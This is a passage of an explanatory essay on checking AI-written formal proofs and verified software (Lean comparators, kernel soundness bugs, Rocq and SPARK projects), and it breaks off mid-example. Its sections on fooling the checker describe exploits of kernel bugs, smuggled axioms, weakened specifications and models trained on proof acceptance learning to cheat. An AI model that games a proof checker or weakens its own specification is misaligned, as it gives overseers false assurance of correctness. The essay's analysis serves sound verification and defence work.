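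A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone remembers to require positive numbers but types a where b should be, giving aⁿ + aⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is true, and a student could prove it by counting factors of 2. The number of factors of 2 in cⁿ is a multiple of n, while the number in 2aⁿ is one more than a multiple of n, so they can't be equal. The kernel would accept this proof, even though it has almost nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

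Both mistakes are easy to spot in a line or two of arithmetic. The Riemann hypothesis takes more knowledge to read. In ordinary notation, the statement in Mathlib is

∀s ∈ ℂ (ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ∧ s ≠ 1 ⇒ Re(s) = ½)

Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4 and so on, every zero of zeta must have real part ½. The statement excludes s = 1 because zeta has no finite value there, but a function in Lean has to return a value everywhere. The Lean code writes the known zeros as −2(n + 1) for natural numbers n, which is correct only because ℕ includes zero, the same convention that causes the error in the Fermat example. If ℕ began at 1, the formula would miss the zero at −2, and the statement would be false.

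*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put this statement into Mathlib more than a year before the proof. Alpöge did not write the statement, and neither he nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof. Specialists in number theory and in Lean had also examined it since it was added.

A sceptic could still worry that Mathlib defines zeta wrongly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT dealt with this by combining the proof with formal versions of two older theorems that restate the hypothesis without zeta, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that the hypothesis holds exactly if, for every positive whole number n,

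σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. The inequality also passed the checks, and anyone who knows school mathematics can read it. Readers who doubt the definition of zeta can therefore rely on this statement and on Lagarias's published theorem.

No such shortcut is known for the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement is a few lines long, but the file containing it draws on over 250,000 lines of a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 of those lines affect the statement's meaning, because they define the groups it lists. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional, or "sporadic", groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

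That argument is partly sound, although it sounds circular. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But the argument doesn't work for a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one of the infinite families included every simple group, the theorem would be true but trivial. The 34 corrections and the length of the proof suggest that this did not happen, but someone has to read the definitions to be sure. Some statements are longer still, such as a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, which needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

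Sometimes the formal statement differs from the advertised theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

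### How a comparator works

Answering Buzzard's second question mostly takes computing power. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

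Even if the code compiles, a trick somewhere in those millions of lines could change what the statement means. A Lean file can redefine notation and even alter how Lean reads the rest of the code. It can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An AI system that added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line.

A comparator is a program that looks for such tricks. People write a "challenge" file, in an environment they trust, containing the theorem's statement with the proof left blank. The AI system supplies a "solution" file with the proof. The comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, which can't run code. According to the description on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, it then guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only axioms on a permitted list and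 passes the kernel. That list could be very short for all three theorems, since nearly all mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. The Fermat and Riemann proofs use just those three.

Nobody has to read the AI system's code, because the trusted base is only the challenge file, the comparator and its sandbox, the computer, and the kernel. A second, independent kernel can be added, and according to Reservoir, the assumption is then that one of the two kernels is correct. Lean's developers recommend a comparator whenever a proof may be malicious, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, counts any unreviewed AI-written proof as possibly malicious.

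The comparator doesn't check whether the challenge file contains the right theorem. Rute (2025) started a discussion among Lean users, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, about how to handle AI proofs of open problems. He pointed out that a trusted party has to write the main statement, and he wanted people to prepare challenge files for well-known open problems in advance. The Riemann proof shows how well that can work. The community wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

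At least one project has already removed human review of proofs. On Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, people carefully review each proposed problem before it joins the collection, but nobody reviews the solutions, which go onto the public leaderboard as soon as the comparator accepts them. This is full autonomy as the argument describes it, with human effort going into the specification. The stakes are low, since a bad solution would only make a competitor lose a place in the ranking.

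### Fooling the checker

A bug in the kernel matters more than a bug in most software. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so if a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of one contradiction, an AI system can use it to prove anything.

AI systems had already produced false proofs before anyone used them to find such a bug. In April 2025, a Lean user noticed that some of the proofs in a paper about DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover, were invalid. Participants in Rute's discussion recalled that, because of a fault in the version of Lean involved, a failed automatic search for a proof could leave a placeholder where the proof should be, without any warning. The fault was not in the kernel, and listing the axioms behind each theorem would have exposed the placeholder. But the episode shows that a system trained to get proofs accepted can end up relying on a fault without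 anyone intending it.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so people who used a comparator were safe.

The next bug did get past the comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof relied on a gap in the kernel, which failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. A fix was ready within an hour,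 as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

Nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, had also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed in a newer version. The disproof placed an invalid expression in the part the official kernel skipped, in a form that the old version of nanoda failed to reject. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same gap as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from it.

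De Moura concludes that checking with independent kernels still works, since it took two different bugs to defeat two kernels, but that users must keep both up to date. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, is less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. (He adds that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind as well.)

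Paulson's record is a fair argument against independent kernels, but an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. Independent kernels also protect much better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. An honest mistake gets through only if every kernel happens to have a gap that accepts it, whereas an attacker can look for a gap in each kernel, not necessarily the same one, and combine them. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describe such a combined attack as a possibility that Kumar had demonstrated.

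Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the kernels themselves. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has been proved to accept only statements that hold in a model built from set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the nonprofit that develops it. Some trust is still needed, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and a bug there could in principle have let a bad proof through. Con-leche's compiler could also be at fault. The developers therefore made con-ron, a version in another language, and proved that it follows the same checking method.

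Proofs about a kernel also assume that Lean's logic is sound. Logicians have shown that this logic is free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory remains so when we add the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, for a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same ones. Few mathematicians worry about such assumptions, and a programming mistake is far more likely to cause trouble.

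The Riemann proof was the first big test of the new kernels. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes an exported proof of over 61 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the newest version of con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean could not process the file because it used a kind of definition they did not yet support. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, some version of each had accepted the proof, as had the official kernel and several checkers written by other people.

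Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A shared fault would be a serious worry if these were the only checks. But dozens of people had compiled the code separately and got the same exported file, and people outside Anthropic had written several of the kernels.

It is still unclear whether an AI system would try to cheat unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen any agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. The DeepSeek case came close, but the fault was outside the kernel. Breitner also reports that 36 checkers now compete on a public site, where a disagreement between any two would point to a bug.

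Two specialists have publicly bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof will go undetected for at least 48 hours. The first wins if, within a year, someone publishes one that passes the comparator and attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, but still takes that long to expose. The flaw may be in the statement or in Lean, but a flaw that nobody ever notices doesn't count. The first specialist expects to win because AI companies train their models on whether Lean accepts a proof, and models trained on a check have often learned to cheat it. His opponent also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks that an exploit will leave odd traces in the exported proof and that people who know Lean's workings have many ways to find them.

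Defenders have an easier time with famous theorems. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture gets expert attention at once, and dozens of people volunteered their computers and time for the Riemann hypothesis. A minor lemma in an unremarkable paper probably wouldn't get even one comparator run.

### What no kernel decides

A kernel checks a proof that 7,919 is prime in the same way as it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth having or whether the proof explains why it is true. Seven specialists in formal proof, including Buzzard, worry that AI companies are losing sight of these questions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue that formal proofs of theorems nobody doubted are valuable only if people can use them to do more mathematics. By that standard, Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's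 Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, and Buzzard is still formalizing a more modern proof himself. When Math Inc. used AI to write code for a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on it found it easier to start again, still with help from AI, than to clean up the code.

Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness alone matters more for new results. OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a written proof that Avigad's group found mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that it was right. They still object that rewarding correctness alone discourages people from working out why a result is true. They praise two other AI results, OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because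 mathematicians understood and built on them.

Even human teams can verify a proof before they fully understand it. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof of his that he did not fully trust. According to slides from the Lean team, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it. But Scholze understood his own proof well enough to write it and explain it to others.

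Nobody was in that position for the Riemann hypothesis when the checks finished. Alpöge promised a readable version. The shorter Lean proof may also help, although at 76,000 lines it would still fill well over a thousand printed pages. KIberblick reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to absorb the ideas.

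## Software that AI agents have built or verified with proofs

Programs run on real machines and take input from strangers, so a theorem about a program has to describe much more than a theorem about numbers. Proofs about software therefore used to take a great deal of work. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), 20 person-years of work on the seL4 operating system kernel produced 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of the kernel's code.

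AI agents now write far longer proofs in a few weeks. How much human review those proofs can replace depends on who wrote the specification and on whether the theorem is about the program people run or only a copy of it.

### From random tests to proofs about every input

Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of bytes to one part of a library, called the entry point. A fuzzer runs the test millions of times on semi-random bytes and saves any input that causes a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each test implies that no input should crash the library, although nobody wrote the tests as formal specifications.

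Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved this requirement for all inputs up to a size limit. In outline, the theorem for a compiled test program P is

∀b (|b| < 64 MB ⇒ P exits normally on input b)

Here b is any sequence of bytes and |b| is its length. A normal exit rules out crashes, forbidden uses of memory and failures of assertions, the checks that a programmer has written into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

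A proof can cover every possible input by reasoning about loops, as the insertion sort proof did. Suppose a library copies a name from a file into a block of 256 bytes, one byte at a time. To prove this safe, Claude would have to show that the program never writes a 257th byte. If the program first checks that the name fits, the proof is easy. If the programmer forgot the check, the proof fails at the write, and a file containing a 300-byte name will trigger the bug. A fuzzer finds the same bug only if it happens to put a long enough name in the right place.

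Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, though specialists would probably have written much shorter proofs.

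OpenNET reports that, along the way, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, which is good evidence that attempting a proof can find bugs that random testing misses. But where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem covers the repaired version, not the one already on people's computers. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for entry points it could not prove, so the 239 are the successes from a longer list.

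The project needed little new human judgment for each library, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests, an automatic procedure turned the tests into specifications, and Claude produced the proofs. Specifications produced this way are weak, usually close to the Silver level on AdaCore's scale, which covers crashes but not correct results. A library that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy most of these theorems. An agent with permission to rewrite a library could therefore ruin it and still satisfy the specification, unless the fuzz test happened to contain an assertion about the output.

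The theorems also describe a fairly unusual computer. Claude worked on programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple set of instructions. Each program ran as a single thread, meaning one sequence of steps at a time, under a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Because the proofs are about the compiled instructions, they don't rely on the compiler being correct. But most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, together with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging this. Many bugs in a library's source code would appear on every processor, so a RISC-V proof is good evidence about the x86 version of the same library, but it isn't a proof about that version.

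The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to supply such proofs for x86, and Leip shows why this is harder than for RISC-V. A RISC-V program can compare two pieces of text with a routine of 14 instructions, four of which are jumps to another point in the code. On x86, glibc uses 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. The project began in mid-September 2026. By the end of October, AI models with expert guidance had helped to produce a proof that covers an x86 program's entire run, from launch to exit.

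That theorem assumes one specific processor and a Linux kernel that never refuses the program's requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches its own code, but restricts what the program may output in that case. "End to end" fairly describes the part of the run that the proof covers, but the theorem does not guarantee that the program always works. According to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), Google DeepMind also has a system for proofs about compiled code, called AlphaProof Code.

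### What two proofs about compression cover

A library that never crashes may still give wrong output. For compression, the obvious condition to add is the one that an AI agent proved for lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib in de Moura's main example. The formal statement appears in a set of slides by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. In ordinary notation it is

∀d, ℓ (|d| < 1,024³ ⇒ decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d)

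where d is the data and ℓ is the compression level. The statement has no condition on speed, so a version that took a week to compress a photograph would satisfy it.

The equation also covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced. The theorem doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with other files, including those an attacker might craft. It also doesn't require the compressed data to follow the zlib format. If the compressor and decompressor shared a private format, the theorem would still hold, but no other program could open the files. The evidence that lean-zip follows the zlib format, like the evidence about output size, comes from zlib's existing tests rather than the proof.

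A fuzz-test theorem about a decompressor would cover every malicious file under 64 MB but would not require any output to be right. The two kinds of theorem therefore complement each other, and a careful specification would include both. Anthropic's project also dealt with the format for one program, the zlib code in the Linux kernel. OpenNET reports that Claude proved this code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard that defines the zlib format. Engineers wrote that standard in the 1990s and many programs depend on it, so it has had far more scrutiny than a specification written for one project. However, the standard is in English, so somebody has to check that the version in formal logic has the same meaning.

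Lean-zip's theorem is about code written in Lean. The running program also depends on the Lean compiler, on the runtime system that manages its memory and on whatever code opens the files. A fault in any of these could crash the program even though the theorem is true. The fuzz-test proofs avoid much of this problem because they cover the compiled program, including the library code linked into it.

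### A processor simulator built from its manual

In both of those projects, the software or its tests existed before the agents started. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, tested whether an agent could build a verified program from a description in ordinary language. The program was a RISC-V interpreter, which imitates a RISC-V processor by carrying out its instructions one at a time. The agent received the processor manual's text for each of 47 instructions. After that, nobody read or edited the code, the specifications or the proofs.

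The agent first wrote a plan in ordinary language, separating calculations from input and output. It then wrote the calculations as functions in Rocq, stated theorems about them and tried to prove the theorems. When Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the error message and a list of what remained to be proved. Once Rocq accepted all the proofs, a tool translated the functions into C++, a common programming language, and dropped the proofs, which the finished program doesn't need.

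One of the instructions, JALR, jumps to another place in the program and remembers where to come back to. Let pc be the address of the current instruction, r the number in the source register (a small storage slot in the processor) and k a fixed offset. Apart from a special case for register 0, which always holds zero, the specification requires

new pc = 2 · ⌊(r + k) / 2⌋ mod 2³²

return address = (pc + 4) mod 2³²

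The first line rounds the target address down to an even number, and "mod 2³²" keeps it within 32 bits. These two equations would permit an interpreter that jumped correctly but also wiped the memory. The sorting specification that requires only ascending order has the same kind of gap. To close it here, the agent's plan added a condition that the memory and every other register stay the same.

The run took less than 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which became 2,848 lines of C++, plus 88 lines of unverified C++ for input and output. The finished interpreter passed all 265 tests. A fuzzer then ran it on 98.2 million inputs over 12 hours without a crash or a hang.

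Fang and Xiong write that it is structurally impossible for a program to pass verification while violating its specification. This is true if Rocq is sound, but the agent wrote the specification as well as the program. If it misread the manual, it could have made the same mistake in the plan, the code and the theorem. A language model also wrote the 265 tests, so they are not a very independent check, and the fuzzer looked only for crashes and hangs. After repeatedly failing to prove a theorem, the agent compared the theorem, the code and the definitions with the manual, and rewrote whichever seemed wrong. Changing the theorem is sensible when it is at fault, but only the agent decided whether it was.

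So the proofs guarantee that the Rocq functions do what the agent took the manual to mean. A processor manual is an unusually favourable case because its writers have tried to remove every ambiguity, and a person could compare the theorems with it one instruction at a time. A vague request for a booking system would leave the agent many more choices. Fang and Xiong have the agent ask the user about any choice the requirements leave open, but this helps only when the agent notices the choice.

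The translation into C++ is another unproved step. Rocq's whole numbers can be as large as necessary, while the C++ code stores them in 64 bits. The numbers in a 32-bit processor fit easily, but in a program with larger numbers, the C++ could overflow and give a wrong answer that the Rocq proof seemed to rule out.

De Moura reports a similar experiment called Radix, in which ten AI agents built a small programming language in Lean over one weekend. They wrote about 7,400 lines of code and 52 theorems, and he wrote none of it. The agents also proved five compiler optimizations correct. Optimizations suit unattended work because they share the same main requirement, that the faster program must do what the slower one did. De Moura still holds that reading the formal statement and confirming that it matches what one meant "remains the human job".

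### How often agents succeed

A year earlier, agents were much less reliable, even when given a specification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and 82% in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover. The tasks differed between languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

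Dafny did worse on a larger job. Fang and Xiong also asked their agent to build the RISC-V interpreter in Dafny, and after 30 minutes it had written 2,070 lines without finishing the verification. Dafny's prover kept timing out without a useful explanation, so the agent tried repeated reformulations. Rocq instead displays the part of the proof that is still missing. Fang and Xiong conclude that Rocq's approach suits AI agents better, but one run in each language is weak evidence for this. An automatic prover may well be the better choice when the task is small enough for it to succeed by itself.

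The checker rejects failed proofs, so a low success rate means that verified software takes more work to produce, not that the accepted programs are less reliable. This assumes the agent can't weaken the specification to get a proof accepted.

### How much human work each new program needs

If every program needs its own specification and a person must read each one, human work still grows with the number of programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes to avoid this by writing one specification for a whole class of tasks, using translation as its example. A correct translation always has the same meaning as the original, so a program can generate the specification for each new translation, and people need to review only that program.

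Theorem Labs built such a generator for translations from Rocq to Lean and applied it to the 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof. For each statement, the generator produced a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. An AI agent wrote the Lean version, and a separate tool converted it back into Rocq so that both versions were in the same language. The agent then had to prove the two versions equivalent. A grader checked that the proof was valid, proved the required theorem and used no extra assumptions.

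Theorem Labs had to define "equivalent" carefully. Two types of data are usually considered equivalent if one can convert each item of the first type into an item of the second, and back again, without losing anything. Applied to statements, this definition requires that a proof of one can be converted into a proof of the other. Any two provable statements trivially meet that requirement, so "1 = 1" would count as a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if both could be proved. Theorem Labs therefore required the parts of the two statements to correspond as well. Without this requirement, the agent could have got worthless translations accepted throughout the book, because many results shared one specification.

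The agents translated 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and held up the other 33, because later statements in the book depend on earlier ones. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The agents succeeded by working on one new statement at a time and treating the earlier translations as settled. They never succeeded when they took on more than nine dependencies at once.

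Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years for the whole job, more than 350 times the human time that the agents' version took. The estimate leaves out the time spent building the generator, and the book is teaching material, not commercial software. Even if the ratio is ten times too high, people would still have needed more than 35 times as long.

Theorem Labs also claims that human oversight stays constant however many tasks the agents complete. That is right about reviewing the specification, but the hard cases are another matter. If R is the time it takes to build and review the generator, q the share of statements that people have to solve themselves and h the hours each one takes, the human time for n statements is

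T(n) = R + q · n · h

In this project, the share of cases that needed a human solution (q) was 6/1,276, or about 0.5%, and each solution took about 2.5 hours (h). A project 100 times as large with the same q would need 600 human solutions and 1,500 hours of work. The claim about oversight still holds, because better models should reduce q and because solving a hard case is different from checking an agent's work. The claim about effort holds only when q is close to zero.

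It also holds only where "correct" means "the same as before". A faithful translation reproduces every bug in the original. Theorem Labs argues that much new development transforms existing features, and that specifications for new features would therefore follow easily from old ones. This is less convincing, because new features can require new decisions. If a shop adds a discount for students, the old program doesn't define who counts as a student, and a person has to decide that before anyone can prove anything about the discount.

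A project by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey suggests more modest time savings when people still contribute ideas. With Claude as his assistant, he wrote a formal account of a safety checker for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. De Moura reports that Sergey produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days and estimated that the work would have taken five or six months without AI, which would make him about four or five times as fast with it. Sergey had to come up with the strategies for some of the proofs himself.

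### Proofs about a copy of the program

Many programs are written in languages that a proof assistant can't read directly. One solution is to copy the program into the proof assistant's own language and prove theorems about the copy. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) uses AI agents to do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The agents copy each function line by line into Lean and test the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they attempt any proofs. A function counts as finished only after an agent that didn't write it has reviewed the work.

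By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean. They had also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

The bug reports are more trustworthy than the theorems because anyone can run the real program and check for the bug. A theorem about a copy applies to the real program only if the copy is accurate, and the evidence for that here comes from tests and an AI reviewer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) draw the same distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalize part of Anthropic's own software, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

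It is hard to state what "correct" means for Python because, as Andrews and Zhang note, the language has no precise written definition, and in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. Anthropic faced this problem when Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To check the new interpreter against CPython itself, Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. They agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. This comparison was a form of validation, because it could reveal mistakes in the formal description that the proof could not.

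Amazon maintains a similar link for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may see or change their data. The program that customers use is written in Rust, and a Lean model about a tenth of its size specifies what it should do. One theorem about the model is that it denies any request that a rule forbids, even if another rule permits it. Every night Amazon runs about 100 million random tests on both the model and the program and compares the answers. According to de Moura, Amazon releases a new version only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date. This is a much stronger check than a single round of testing, although it could still miss a rare difference between the model and the program.

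A proof can replace tests as the link between a formal model and the code. Engineers working on the blockchain Monad modeled a rule about account balances in Rocq before anyone had written the code. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that trying to prove the rule sound exposed a design bug within a few weeks. The engineers later proved that the C++ function that applies the rule is equivalent to the model, so the theorem covers that function without depending on whether somebody thought of the right test.

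Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptography library, in Rust and using a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust into Lean, so nobody has to write or update a second version by hand. The proofs do rely on Aeneas translating the code correctly. When engineers rewrite a routine to run faster on new hardware, they also have to repair its proof, which de Moura calls unavoidable but manageable. The theorem about the routine's output can stay the same. An AI agent could therefore make such a change without anyone reviewing whether the output is still right, but a person would have to check whether the running time leaks secrets unless the specification covered that too.

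## When the proof holds but the specification is wrong

Anyone who checks a formal specification needs something to compare it with. For the RISC-V interpreter that was the processor manual, and for zlib it was the published standard. Most software has no such document, and even a perfect manual describes only the machine. People usually want a result outside the machine, such as an aircraft that stops before the end of the runway or a message that only its recipient can read.

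### Assumptions about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how specifications relate to such wishes in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement R describes how the world should be. A specification S covers only the boundary between the machine and the world, such as the signals that reach the machine and the commands it sends out. To get from S to R, people need assumptions W about how the rest of the world behaves. In one common notation, the relation is

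W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. Formal verification shows that a program meets S. People get R only if W is also true.

Jackson's example was the thrust reversers on an Airbus A320, which slow the plane after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. They have to work on the runway and must never come on in the air. In simplified form, with ⇔ meaning "exactly when":

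R: the reversers are available ⇔ the plane is moving on the runway

S: the reversers are available ⇔ the wheel sensors send pulses

W: the wheel sensors send pulses ⇔ the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning ⇔ the plane is moving on the runway

S and W together link the reversers to the runway, so R follows. But on a wet runway, a film of water can lift the tyres off the surface, and the plane then slides with its wheels hardly turning. The last part of W is then false, and software that meets S will keep the reversers off when the pilots need them.

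Something close to this happened on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa A320 landed in heavy rain in Warsaw. The real software raised the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the plane onto its wheels, only if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight or the wheels were turning fast enough. The reversers needed weight on both legs. The pilots expected a crosswind, so they put the right wheels down first. The left wheels touched down about nine seconds later, and until then neither the spoilers nor the reversers worked. The plane ran off the end of the runway into an earth bank, and two of the 70 people on board died.

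The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in changing wind, but also named design features that limited braking. The software had worked as its designers specified, so proving that it met the specification would not have changed how it behaved. Looser conditions for raising the spoilers would have helped in Warsaw, but would also have made it easier for them to come up in flight.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof compares a program with a model of the world, and that no proof compares the model with the world itself. Every model leaves most things out, but the program acts in a world that contains them. In October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after picking up the rising moon. If the model of the sky had no moon in it, a valid proof about the radar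 software could not have prevented the false alarm.

James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove theorems about algorithms, because algorithms are abstract, but can learn how a program behaves on a physical machine only by observing it. Ten computer scientists protested to the journal that he had misrepresented what verification is for.

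Fetzer is right that any chip may fail, whatever anyone has proved about the program on it, but a proof still removes whole classes of error from the code. If verified software fails, investigators can concentrate on the assumptions and the hardware. How useful this is depends on how much W, the set of assumptions about the world, has to contain. For a decompression library, W requires little more than that memory keeps what the program stores there, while for a landing aircraft it includes rain, wind, tyres and the pilots' habits.

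### Security software with a prover as the judge

Software that communicates with other programs falls between these cases, because its specification has to be compatible with them. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes how AI agents at the German company secunet wrote nearly 76,000 lines of security software in Ada and SPARK. The code includes encryption routines, several protocols for secure connections and a messaging client that runs without an ordinary operating system.

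SPARK's verification tool, GNATprove, checks a program against its specification by generating many small statements, called proof obligations, which automatic solvers try to prove. For example, one obligation might be that an index never runs past the end of a list. The agent started from a published standard or a description in ordinary language. It wrote tests, then contracts specifying what each routine needs and guarantees, and then the code. When an obligation remained unproved, the agent had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing or weak annotation, or a limit of the solver. It tried quick repairs before giving the solver more time. A human supervisor chose among the agent's proposals and watched for cheating, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs.

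The tools eventually proved all 49,280 obligations, about 5,000 of which concern a data structure that a person wrote. The total is a poor measure of how strong the theorems are. The agents reached functional correctness for some simpler parts, including the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange. For every protocol, and for all the encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers, the proofs establish only that the program has no run-time errors, which is the Silver level on AdaCore's scale.

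Philipp estimates that comparable verification by hand takes 20 to 40 times as long as supervising the agent. The estimate is based on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. The agent needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar program and proof. That is a factor of 40, and counting the time spent on review and on improving the agent's instructions lowers it to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It also concerns Silver-level proofs, so it doesn't show how long proving functional correctness would take.

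Some serious bugs got past every proof. One was in SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to another computer. Both computers calculate their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The items are a shared secret K, a value H that identifies the exchange, a letter X that gives each key its purpose, and a session identifier. With ‖ meaning "followed by", the standard requires the first line below, and the agent wrote the second:

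HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

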